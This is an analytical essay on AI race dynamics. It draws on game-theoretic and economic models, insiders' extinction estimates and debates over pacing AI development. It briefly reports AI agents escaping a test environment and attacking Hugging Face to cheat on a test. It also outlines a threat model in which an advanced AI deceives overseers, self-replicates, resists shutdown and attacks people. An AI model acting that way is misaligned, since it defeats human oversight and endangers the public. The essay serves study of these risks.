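# How Failures of Individual and Collective Rationality Could Lead to an Avoidable AI Catastrophe

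## What would make an AI catastrophe an avoidable failure of rationality?

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Many of the people who run or work at these companies continue to build AI even though they think it could lead to an extinction-level outcome, meaning the death of all or nearly all humans, or a permanent loss of human control that leads to it. Game theorists, psychologists, and scholars of organisations and international relations have all tried to explain this conduct, but their explanations differ on whether anyone involved is making a mistake.

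### What the builders say and what they do

Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, some months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, agreeing that reducing this risk "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 Amodei estimated a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a figure repeated in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

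In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), publicly supported him. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and says of Anthropic that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human.

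Days later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for pacing, or holding capabilities to a rate that safety work can match. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting, and Anthropic has not halted. At the end of November he announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, in a passage that the forum user StanislavKrym (2026) reposted. In the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

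The insiders who issue these warnings probably believe them, though hype may colour the wording. Some critics see no puzzle here because they think the warnings are advertising. They argue that frightening talk raises a company's valuation and invites rules that suit the leading firms. The motive exists, and Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind has urged listeners to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. But advertising is a poor explanation for why a man would give up his job to issue the warning. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, says that more senior employees are more concerned, and Axios' reporters describe months of conversations in which dozens of insiders sounded increasingly frightened.

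### How it could happen, and how likely people think it is

People fear two kinds of AI catastrophe. The first is loss of control over systems with unintended goals. Developers train a model rather than writing out its aims, so it can end up pursuing something they did not intend. In July 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) running on an unreleased OpenAI model got out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, they did so mainly to learn how the test worked and cheat on it. A far more capable system with similarly unintended goals could deceive its overseers, copy itself to machines they do not control and resist being shut down. If people stood in its way, it might use engineered viruses or attacks on infrastructure against them. Recursive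 self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement, could produce such a system before anyone learned to contain it. The second kind is misuse, in which a government or small group uses AI to design a pathogen or weapon it could not have made unaided.

Estimates of the probability range from almost zero to near certainty. The table's figures come from Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) and the two Axios articles above, except those for Irving and Nanda, which come from interviews that Smartmania reports.

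| Person | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | "Doom" | 99.99% |
| Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Human extinction | About 50% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | Human extinction | 10–20% |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "Doom" | Up to 20% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Death of all humans within ten years | Over 10% |
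| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Human extinction | At least 10% |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | "Doom" | "A lot less likely" than nuclear holocaust |

These people are not all estimating the same thing. "Doom" can mean literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, and most of the figures have no date.

Survey estimates are only slightly more consistent. AI Impacts has polled AI researchers since 2016, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The question covered extinction and any similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18%. Only one in ten of the invited researchers replied, and staff of the frontier developers are probably under-represented, since their employers now publish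 less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% from an audience at Harvard University that answered a version of the same question. That figure seems to be high largely because people who attend an event on AI risk are already worried. A 2022 forecasting tournament produced lower estimates. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) gives its highest group median as 4.75% by 2100, though individual answers in nearly every group ranged from zero to about 75%.

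These numbers cannot be measured the way airline accident rates are, from a century of flights, because there is no record of AI extinctions to count. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, add that no validated model supports the numbers either, and conclude that governments should not act on them. Expertise does not fill the gap, since Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found signs in their own survey that AI researchers are poor forecasters. Hinton said in September 2026 that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", but that 10% within a decade seemed to him not unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

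Narayanan and Kapoor are right about where the numbers come from, but the puzzle remains because it depends on what the builders believe. Someone who sincerely believes there is a one-in-ten chance that the AI they are building will kill everybody has to reconcile that belief with continuing to build it, even if the figure is poorly supported.

### Individual and collective rationality

A person is individually rational when her beliefs follow the evidence and her actions serve her aims, whether those aims are selfish or generous, cautious or reckless. Nobody fully meets this standard. People have limited time, information and computing ability, so they use shortcuts. Decision-making under these limits is called bounded rationality.

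A group fails at collective rationality when it ends up with one outcome although every member would have preferred another that was within reach. This can happen even when each member is rational. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, played here by two AI companies, A and B, that each choose to pace or to race. In each cell, A's payoff comes first and B's second. The numbers are invented and only rank the outcomes for each company from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

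| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing too and 4 by racing ahead to take the market. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing, since it loses its place while the danger from B's system remains, and 2 by racing. So A does better to race whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, when both could have had 3. Both racing is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no actor gains by changing only its own. Neither company has misread any evidence or acted against its aims. This is a collective action problem, a situation in which each actor's best individual choice leads to a result that all like less than one they could reach together.

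This can happen even if the companies aren't greedy. The payoffs stand for whatever each company cares about. If both care only about humanity's survival, but each trusts itself and not the other to handle a powerful system, each may still rank "we race, they pace" first.

A small change in the payoffs can turn the race into a coordination problem. Suppose that racing ahead of a pacing rival is worth 2 instead of 4, because a catastrophe would kill the winner too. Now A prefers to pace if it expects B to pace, and to race only if it expects B to race. Both pacing and both racing are equilibria, and the companies lack confidence in each other. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) similarly distinguishes coordination problems, where individual and collective interests mostly agree, from competitive races, where they diverge and cooperation is harder to achieve.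 Researchers build formal models of the AI race largely to find out which set of payoffs is more realistic.

Both versions of the game leave out almost everyone who bears the risk. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who acts. Extinction risk is an extreme case, because the staff of the few companies imposing it bear only a tiny share. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who named users and the general public as the most exposed to harm from AI, and developers and governments as the most responsible for preventing it. Two companies could therefore settle on a result that suits them both but imposes a risk the public would refuse if asked.

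### Avoidable, and avoidable in hindsight

An outcome is avoidable if the actors whose choices produced it, here mainly developers and the governments able to restrain them, could have jointly taken another course that they would have preferred. They must have been able to carry it out with the technology and institutions of the time, including whatever means they had of checking on one another. What they would have preferred depends on their own aims and the evidence then within their reach. If it depended instead on what they believed when they chose, people who deceived themselves into racing would never count as having had an alternative, since they preferred to race at the time.

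A catastrophe that was avoidable only in hindsight is not necessarily a failure of rationality. Suppose a developer tests a model with the best available methods, finds nothing, releases it and loses control through a flaw that no test of the day could have detected. Commentators could then name the step that would have prevented the disaster, but that alone would not show that anyone chose badly, because nearly every accident looks preventable once its cause is known. The case changes if the people involved already thought that releasing a system they could not fully test was too great a gamble. It therefore matters that Hubinger wrote in advance that his company has no plan for controlling superintelligence, because this shows he was aware of the gap even if he did not know what would go wrong.

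Hindsight can also make a bad gamble look like a good one because it succeeded. Altman told Axios (2026) in September that "it has all gone quite well so far". That is a fair comment on the past, but a long run of good results is weak evidence about an event that could happen only once.

Commentators disagree about whether a better course is feasible today. Amodei holds that the right choices can make the risks very small while development continues, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that he asserts this more than he argues it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement between the two countries. If Amodei is right, a few companies and their government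 can take a good course on their own, but if Lifland is right, how much of the danger is avoidable depends on whether Washington and Beijing can strike a deal and check that it holds.

### Three rival explanations

Coxon's account of his two former employers contains two of the explanations. At OpenAI, he wrote in a post that TechSpot reproduces, many people "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He is accusing them of faulty reasoning, in which they either misjudge the danger or judge it correctly and fail to act on what they know. They may reason badly because the comfortable conclusion is also the profitable one (motivated reasoning), or because a danger without precedent is hard to grasp even for someone with nothing to gain.

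He wrote that Anthropic's people understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no one else will act responsibly. Each company's reasoning may be sound and the joint result still bad, as in the payoff table. Better judgement inside one company would then change little. The rivals would need to change the payoffs or find a way to trust each other. Promises alone may not create that trust, because a company that would gain by breaking its word later cannot easily make others believe it now (a commitment problem).

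The remaining explanation involves no failure of rationality. People who keep building AI may have different values from their critics, or different estimates of the risk. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and argues that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Someone who gives those losses great weight can accept a risk that others would not. Altman says that a 10% chance of destroying humanity by the end of the decade would be unacceptable and that OpenAI has not taken such a risk, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. If that is his honest reading of thin evidence, he may be mistaken without being irrational. A catastrophe caused this way would not be avoidable in the strict sense, since the actors preferred the course they took,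 but the people they harmed would have every reason to call it a wrong.

The explanations differ in what they imply a developer would do if all its rivals verifiably slowed down. A company caught in a bad equilibrium would slow down too. One that thinks the danger is small, or the benefits worth the risk, would carry on, and so might one whose leaders had talked themselves out of their fears. Honest disagreement and self-deception therefore look alike from outside, and telling them apart requires asking whether the leaders' estimates change with the evidence or with their interests. Amodei's public position fits the bad equilibrium best, because he wants other companies, and then other countries, to coordinate their pace. His six-week delay shows that a company can slow down somewhat on its own. Irving thinks much more is possible, arguing that the companies overstate how far they face a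 pure coordination problem and that any of them could simply stop.

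## Can it be rational for one person or company to build something that might kill everyone?

AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argues that people would probably still have an economic incentive to build an AI system even if they knew it might cause human extinction. Most of the loss would fall on people other than the builder, who may also expect someone else to create the same danger. A builder can therefore understand the risk, want humanity to survive, and still do better for herself by going ahead.

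### The builder's share of the cost

Suppose the head of an AI company believes that its next project will raise the chance of extinction by, say, half a percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, that amounts to 40 million expected deaths (8 billion multiplied by 0.5%). Economists commonly value an American life at about $10 million, based on the extra pay people accept for slightly more dangerous work. For example, a worker who accepts an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of dying for $1,000 is valuing her life at $10 million. As Polborn (2025) notes in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, this does not mean that many people would agree to die for that amount.

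If a life is valued at $10 million, a project with a half-percent chance of killing everyone costs the world $400 trillion in expected lives, more than three times what the world economy produces in a year. The head of the company bears only her own risk of dying, which comes to $50,000. She might want more than that to accept the risk, since it is far bigger than most workers take, but even $500,000 would be small compared with a founder's stake in a leading AI company. Courts can make a firm pay for poisoning a river, but they couldn't make the company pay for an extinction because nobody would be left to sue.

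AI Impacts gives the example of a developer who sees a 1% chance that his model is the dangerous one. He values humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as his career. His expected loss from going ahead is therefore less than a tenth of his career, and he would lose more by calling off the project. Similarly, a customer who fears that AI is gradually displacing humanity may still hire an AI lawyer for $100 instead of a human for $10,000, because one purchase adds almost nothing to the danger.

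This reasoning works only for a builder who cares very little about strangers. If the head of the company valued each stranger's life at one-millionth of her own, the lives of the other 8 billion people would together matter to her as much as 8,000 of her own. The half-point risk would then cost her $400 million. AI Impacts observes that people rarely give much of their wealth to poorer strangers who would benefit more from it, so perhaps few builders care even that much. But leaders who say they are building AI for humanity's benefit can't easily use this defence. To justify the risk, they have to argue either that holding back would achieve nothing or that the gamble is a good one for everybody.

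### "Someone else will build it"

If a rival would create the same half-point of danger anyway, cancelling the project would save nobody. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied this reasoning to the United States in September 2026, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

The argument is sound if stopping changes nothing, but it weakens quickly if stopping changes a little. Suppose the rival would create only four-fifths of the danger if the company stopped. Stopping would then remove a tenth of a percentage point of risk, or 8 million expected deaths. The head of the company would reduce the risk to herself by an amount she values at only $10,000, so if she is selfish, she has even less reason to stop than before. If she cares about everyone, the 8 million expected deaths still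 give her a strong reason to stop.

If a leading developer paused, its followers would probably slow down somewhat too, because they learn from its products and published research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that a company in the lead could use some of that lead for extra precautions and still finish first. He adds that current leads are a few months at most, which limits what one company can do alone. A careful developer that slows down too early may also give up the lead it would need when its systems become truly dangerous.

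The least cautious developer has the weakest claim to the excuse that others will go ahead anyway. In Polborn's model of competing developers, the one that takes the fewest precautions sets the risk for everyone. A more careful company can then loosen its safeguards to the same level without adding danger, but the least cautious one could lower the risk by tightening its own. The excuse is also somewhat circular when several companies use it, since each may be right about the others only because they are all making the same argument.

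Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, had good reason to use this excuse but didn't accept it. In 1942, the project's leaders feared that Germany would get the atomic bomb first, while some of their physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Compton later wrote that even slavery under the Nazis would be better than running that risk. In the account that Polborn quotes, he would have stopped if the probability had been above about three in a million, and the project continued because calculations put it slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision fantasy, since the real question was whether the physicists had chosen the right model. Still, Compton thought some risks were too high to take even to beat Hitler, and the half-point risk in the example above is more than 1,600 times his limit.

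### The case that nobody is making a mistake

Some defenders of rapid AI development don't think developers are caught in a trap. In an online debate in 2025, one participant argued that AI developers would die in a catastrophe and would profit from success, so they already have reason to weigh both. He attributed the dispute to ordinary disagreement over facts and values.

His opponent replied that a company facing competitors considers only how much it adds to the risk they already create, and that a slight lead can decide whether it makes a fortune or goes bankrupt. He thought that most leaders who expect to build very powerful AI would take a year or two for safety testing if they had no rivals. But he agreed that most companies and governments would not want a permanent ban, even if they put the chance of disaster above 10%.

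Developers have reason to weigh both the risks and the benefits of AI, but their own stake is only part of each. If AI killed everyone, they would die too, but their deaths would be a tiny fraction of the loss, and they collect a much larger fraction of the profits. However, their profits are smaller than the total benefit. A patient whose life is saved by a drug designed with AI gains far more than she pays for it. Whether private incentives push development too fast therefore depends on what the gamble is worth to everyone, including people who own no shares.

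A few people do not see the replacement of humanity by AI as a loss. Häggström calls them "successionists" in *Full speed ahead!* (2026). Evidence that AI could displace humanity gives such a person little reason to stop building it. It is unclear how many AI researchers hold this view, but most builders who publicly discuss extinction describe it as something to prevent.

### How much risk would be worth taking?

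The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk a planner acting for everybody should accept in return for economic growth. His model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, assumes that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. The planner keeps going as long as

yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth,

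where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the value is roughly 6. Since 1% × 6 is less than 10%, the planner starts. As people grow richer, an extra dollar means less to them and a year of life becomes worth more dollars. The planner stops when its value reaches 10.

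When the planner stops depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing (logarithmic utility), the planner uses AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction reaches one in three. If wellbeing levels off towards a ceiling, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years and accepts a 4% chance of extinction for a 57% rise in consumption. If the yearly risk is 2%, the planner never starts, because 2% × 6 is more than 10%. Jones says he made up both yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off.

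He then considered a one-time gamble and added the possibility that AI halves the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk the planner would accept. A higher coefficient means extra consumption loses value faster.

| Risk-aversion coefficient | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
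|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because wealth can raise wellbeing only up to a limit. Longer lifespans justify a much larger risk because they add years of life, which are also what extinction takes away. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, as several insiders do, should refuse the gamble if AI brings only riches and accept it if AI also doubles lifespans. Two people could therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about whether to build AI, without either reasoning badly.

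Jones's planner cares about everyone, but a company need not. The model also treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people would consider extinction far worse. It leaves out the option of waiting while research makes AI safer. Houlden (*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, 2024) added safety progress to the model and, after correcting an error in his code in 2025, found that a pause is best in some cases. One of Jones's results also casts doubt on greed as an explanation, because the rich gain least from extra consumption and have the most to lose by dying. A billionaire who cared only about his own comfort should therefore be more cautious than most people.

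Bostrom asks what would give people alive today the longest and best lives, leaving consumption aside. He assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance that it kills everyone is *x*, launching it gives (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 whenever *x* is below about 97%. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

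The 97% threshold compares launching now with never launching. Waiting while safety improves is often better. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best choice is to launch immediately when the risk starts at 5%, wait about eight months when it starts at 20%, and wait more than nine years when it starts at 50%. Bostrom roughly advises moving quickly towards highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully, because researchers will learn most once they have the actual system to study. He stresses that a badly run pause could do harm, for example by driving development into military programmes or less careful countries.

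Bostrom's model overstates the harm of short delays. It gives people an average of 40 more years to live, which at a constant death rate means that 2.5% of them die each year. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence ended nearly all death at once, a year's delay would therefore be worth it for people alive today if it cut the extinction risk by about one percentage point. The half-point project from the earlier example would have to end those deaths roughly eight months sooner to leave people alive today no worse off. Someone can therefore accept Bostrom's values and still think that racing to save a few months isn't worth the risk.

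He also sets aside future generations. Binder (2021) concluded in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. Häggström doubts that most people would take even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Many care about their children or about the world continuing after them, which average lifespan does not measure.

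### Nobody asked the passengers

A patient who undergoes risky surgery has agreed to it, but AI companies decide to take the risk on everyone's behalf and collect the money. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares the companies to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, although the driver, unlike the companies, asks his passengers first.

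Häggström accepts that the medical rule cannot be applied unchanged, because giving 8 billion people a veto would block almost any large project. He asks instead for democratic approval, and in *Full speed ahead!* suggests a solid majority of the world's population. Delay also affects people who did not choose it, including patients who would die before a cure arrived. This strengthens the case for consulting the public, who could die either way, and gives the companies no special authority to choose for them.

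Even a risk the public had approved could grow if taken repeatedly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model. If every release carried a separate 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Yet a company deciding on one release considers only that release's 2%, just as the developer in AI Impacts' example considers only the immediate 1%.

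### If slowing down together were easy

If all developers could slow down together, each certain that the others would too, those racing only because of their rivals should slow down. Those who think the gamble is worth taking would carry on, perhaps with a short pause near the end. Neither group would still fully account for the risk to everyone else, so a pace agreed among developers alone would probably be slower than today's but faster than the public would choose.

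The defender of rapid development in the 2025 debate said that if AI companies truly wanted everyone to slow down, they would be lobbying for it, and he knew of none that were. In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that Reece (2026) quotes as saying that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks. Amodei signed it and Anthropic endorsed it, as Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). This is some evidence that at least one developer, Anthropic, wants collective restraint. It is weaker evidence about what the companies would do if they had the option, because asking for it is easy and an employee's signature does not bind an employer. People who want to buy time may also want very different amounts of it, from the few months that Bostrom often finds best to the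 many years that Lifland thinks safety would take.

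## Why do developers race when they say they would rather go slower?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, a questioner asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard if both men mean what they say.

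Economists, philosophers and political scientists have built several mathematical models to answer this question. They choose most of the numbers themselves, so nobody can use the models to estimate how dangerous AI is. The models are useful for working out which conditions would make sensible companies race, and whether sharing information, merging or signing an agreement would help.

### Trading safety for speed

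*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that several later ones build on or challenge. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

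A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *e* whenever the AI works, so the expected gain is ε × *se*/μ. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

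*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. All the teams reason the same way and make the same cut, so nobody gets ahead. Each still wins with probability 1/*n*, only now with a more dangerous AI, and all of them would have done better by keeping every precaution.

The table shows the probability of disaster from their formulas when μ is 2, meaning that differences in capability can count for up to twice as much as dropping all precautions.

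| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Hostility makes the race more dangerous, and so does adding teams in most cases. More surprisingly, information about capabilities can too. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level depends on how far ahead of the second it is. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, because if it were more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the teams would be safest if none of them knew where it stood.

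That conclusion assumes that the team with even a slightly higher score always wins. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, let luck play a part. In their model, teams compete less when they learn they are far apart and more when they learn they are close. Making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. They think real AI development is less predictable than that, since progress depends on computing power, algorithms and chance. They also find that the race becomes riskier if a losing team's AI can cause a disaster too, partly because each team then relies on the others' precautions.

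In both models the teams choose once and cannot respond to each other. Hassabis and Amodei were talking about slowing down if others do too, which requires companies to watch their rivals and react.

### Stopping where a rival can see it

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance their technology at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. Better technology raises a firm's own profits and lowers its rival's. It also raises the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. The hazard rate depends only on the more advanced firm's technology, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that stops keeps earning from its existing technology, so at each moment a firm that is still advancing compares the percentage growth in profit from continuing with the hazard rate if it does. If continuing adds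 5% a year to its profits and the hazard rate is 3% a year, it continues.

As the technology advances, the hazard eventually outweighs the growth, even for a firm that expects to pull ahead of a rival that has stopped. If each firm immediately sees what the other does and knows the other is rational, a firm that stops at that point knows its rival will then want to stop too. Stopping first therefore doesn't put it at a disadvantage, and both firms stop. They may still stop later than a monopolist would, because having a rival can raise the return on getting ahead.

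Both conditions can fail. When news of a rival's stop travels slowly, a firm that stops alone may be behind for a long time before its rival follows, so in some equilibria neither ever stops and disaster is eventually certain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a firm that suspects its rival of being a "crazy type" that will never stop, whatever the danger. If the suspicion is strong enough, two rational firms race until disaster strikes. At moderate levels of trust, they might stop at once or race forever, depending on what each expects the other to do. At high levels, they are very unlikely to race forever. According to Jacob Coxon, Anthropic's staff distrust their rivals in much this way.

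When firms trust each other moderately, better monitoring can make stopping together unstable. If a firm can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it may prefer to wait for that confirmation instead of stopping first, and its rival may do the same. Stopping together becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

### A race against a safety threshold

Few developers propose to stop for good. In a second model, from September 2026, the same two economists let each firm choose its speed, up to a maximum of 1, and change it at any time. They added a safety threshold, the highest capability that current safety methods can handle, which rises at a fixed speed *g*. There is no danger until the more capable firm goes above the threshold, and then both firms face the same hazard of a disaster that ends both their profits. Racing means moving at full speed, and pacing means staying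 on the threshold by moving at *g*.

A firm's profits grow at a rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrink at a smaller rate β when its rival's does. Each firm's profits therefore grow at α − β if both race and at *g*(α − β) if both pace. Firms discount future profits at a rate *r*.

Suppose that *r* is 0.10, α − β is 0.06 and *g* is 0.5, so that safety improves half as fast as capabilities can, and that the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ a year. These are invented numbers. Starting from a tie on the threshold, the value of joint pacing to each firm, in multiples of its current yearly profit, is

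1 / (0.10 − 0.5 × 0.06) = 1 / 0.07, or about 14.3.

Joint racing is worth 1 / (0.10 + λ − 0.06), since the hazard reduces expected future profits in the same way as discounting does. With a hazard of 1% a year, the value is 20, so both firms are better off racing. With a hazard of 5%, it is 11.1, so both are better off pacing. Racing and pacing are worth the same when the hazard is 3% a year. In general, the break-even hazard is (1 − *g*)(α − β), the growth that both firms give up by pacing, and it doesn't depend on the discount rate.

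The 3% figure comes from comparing what each firm gets if both pace with what it gets if both race. Whether pacing or racing is an equilibrium depends instead on what one firm can gain by changing course alone. There are two equilibrium cutoffs, and the lower one happens to be 3% as well. Below it, joint pacing is not an equilibrium, because either firm can race and get at least its joint-racing payoff whatever the other does. The upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)α, which depends on α but not on β. If α is 0.09 and β is 0.03, the upper cutoff is 4.5% a year.

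| Hazard above the threshold | Equilibria when firms respond to current positions |
|---|---|
| Below 3% a year | Only racing |
| 3% to 4.5% a year | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 4.5% a year | Only pacing |

The cutoffs differ because a leader's loss from slowing down depends on what its rival does. A leader that slows down alone gives up 4.5 percentage points of yearly growth. If its rival slows down too, it gets 1.5 points back, because the rival is no longer reducing its profits as quickly. So when the hazard is, say, 4%, slowing down together is worthwhile, but slowing down against a rival who is sure to keep racing isn't. Two companies facing a hazard in this middle range could both truthfully say they would rather go slower and still keep racing. The range is wider when more of each firm's growth comes from taking profits from the other.

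Faster safety research makes AI safer and makes pacing easier to agree on. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 1.5% and 2.25%, because firms give up less growth by pacing.

Pacing is harder when developers start late. If the leader is slightly above the threshold, it may pause until safety research and its rival have caught up, after which both pace. If it is far above, waiting would expose it to danger and mean giving up too much growth, so it races on to keep its lead. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence suggests that capabilities could be far ahead of safety research by the time companies are ready to close the gap.

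### Hidden progress

Firms in this model can hold each other to a slower pace by threatening to race again if either breaks away. The threat works less well if capabilities are secret. If a firm's progress becomes visible only after a delay, the firm can race unnoticed during that time and build a lead that its rival can no longer close by racing in response. Companies use their AI models internally before releasing them, and the OpenAI model whose agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased at the time.

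Pacing can survive a longer delay when the hazard is higher. With the same invented numbers, the economists' formula gives a limit of about one year when the hazard is 3.1% and nearly six years when it is 3.5%. Above 4.5%, firms that are pacing have no reason to break away, however long the delay. Racing together remains an equilibrium at any delay. The exact limits mean little because they depend on made-up growth rates, but the pattern shows that secrecy does the most damage when pacing is only slightly better than racing.

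The economists suggest that companies could gain by letting outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, track their internal progress. The earlier warning that knowledge about rivals is dangerous concerns a different kind of knowledge. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong their rivals are just before a single, final choice. The economists instead consider a firm that learns what its rival is doing while there is still time to respond. An evaluator would help by confirming that a company was keeping to an agreed pace, even if measuring exactly who was ahead might not help.

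### How much of the speed comes from the prize?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the reasons for racing and measure them. In the model, three companies go through a takeoff period, which begins when AI automates the engineering of AI and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, while safety research gets a fixed 5%. Going slower leaves more time to learn how to make the later, more dangerous systems safe. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a company's chances of winning it.

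A company in this position has three reasons to hurry:

- **Discounting.** It prefers to have its profits sooner.
- **The hazard externality.** It counts only the risk to its own business, so it ignores two-thirds of the danger that its speed creates for the three companies.
- **The contest.** A head start takes the prize away from its rivals. In Gan's calibration, a one-year lead over two level rivals raises a company's chance of winning from 33% to 55%.

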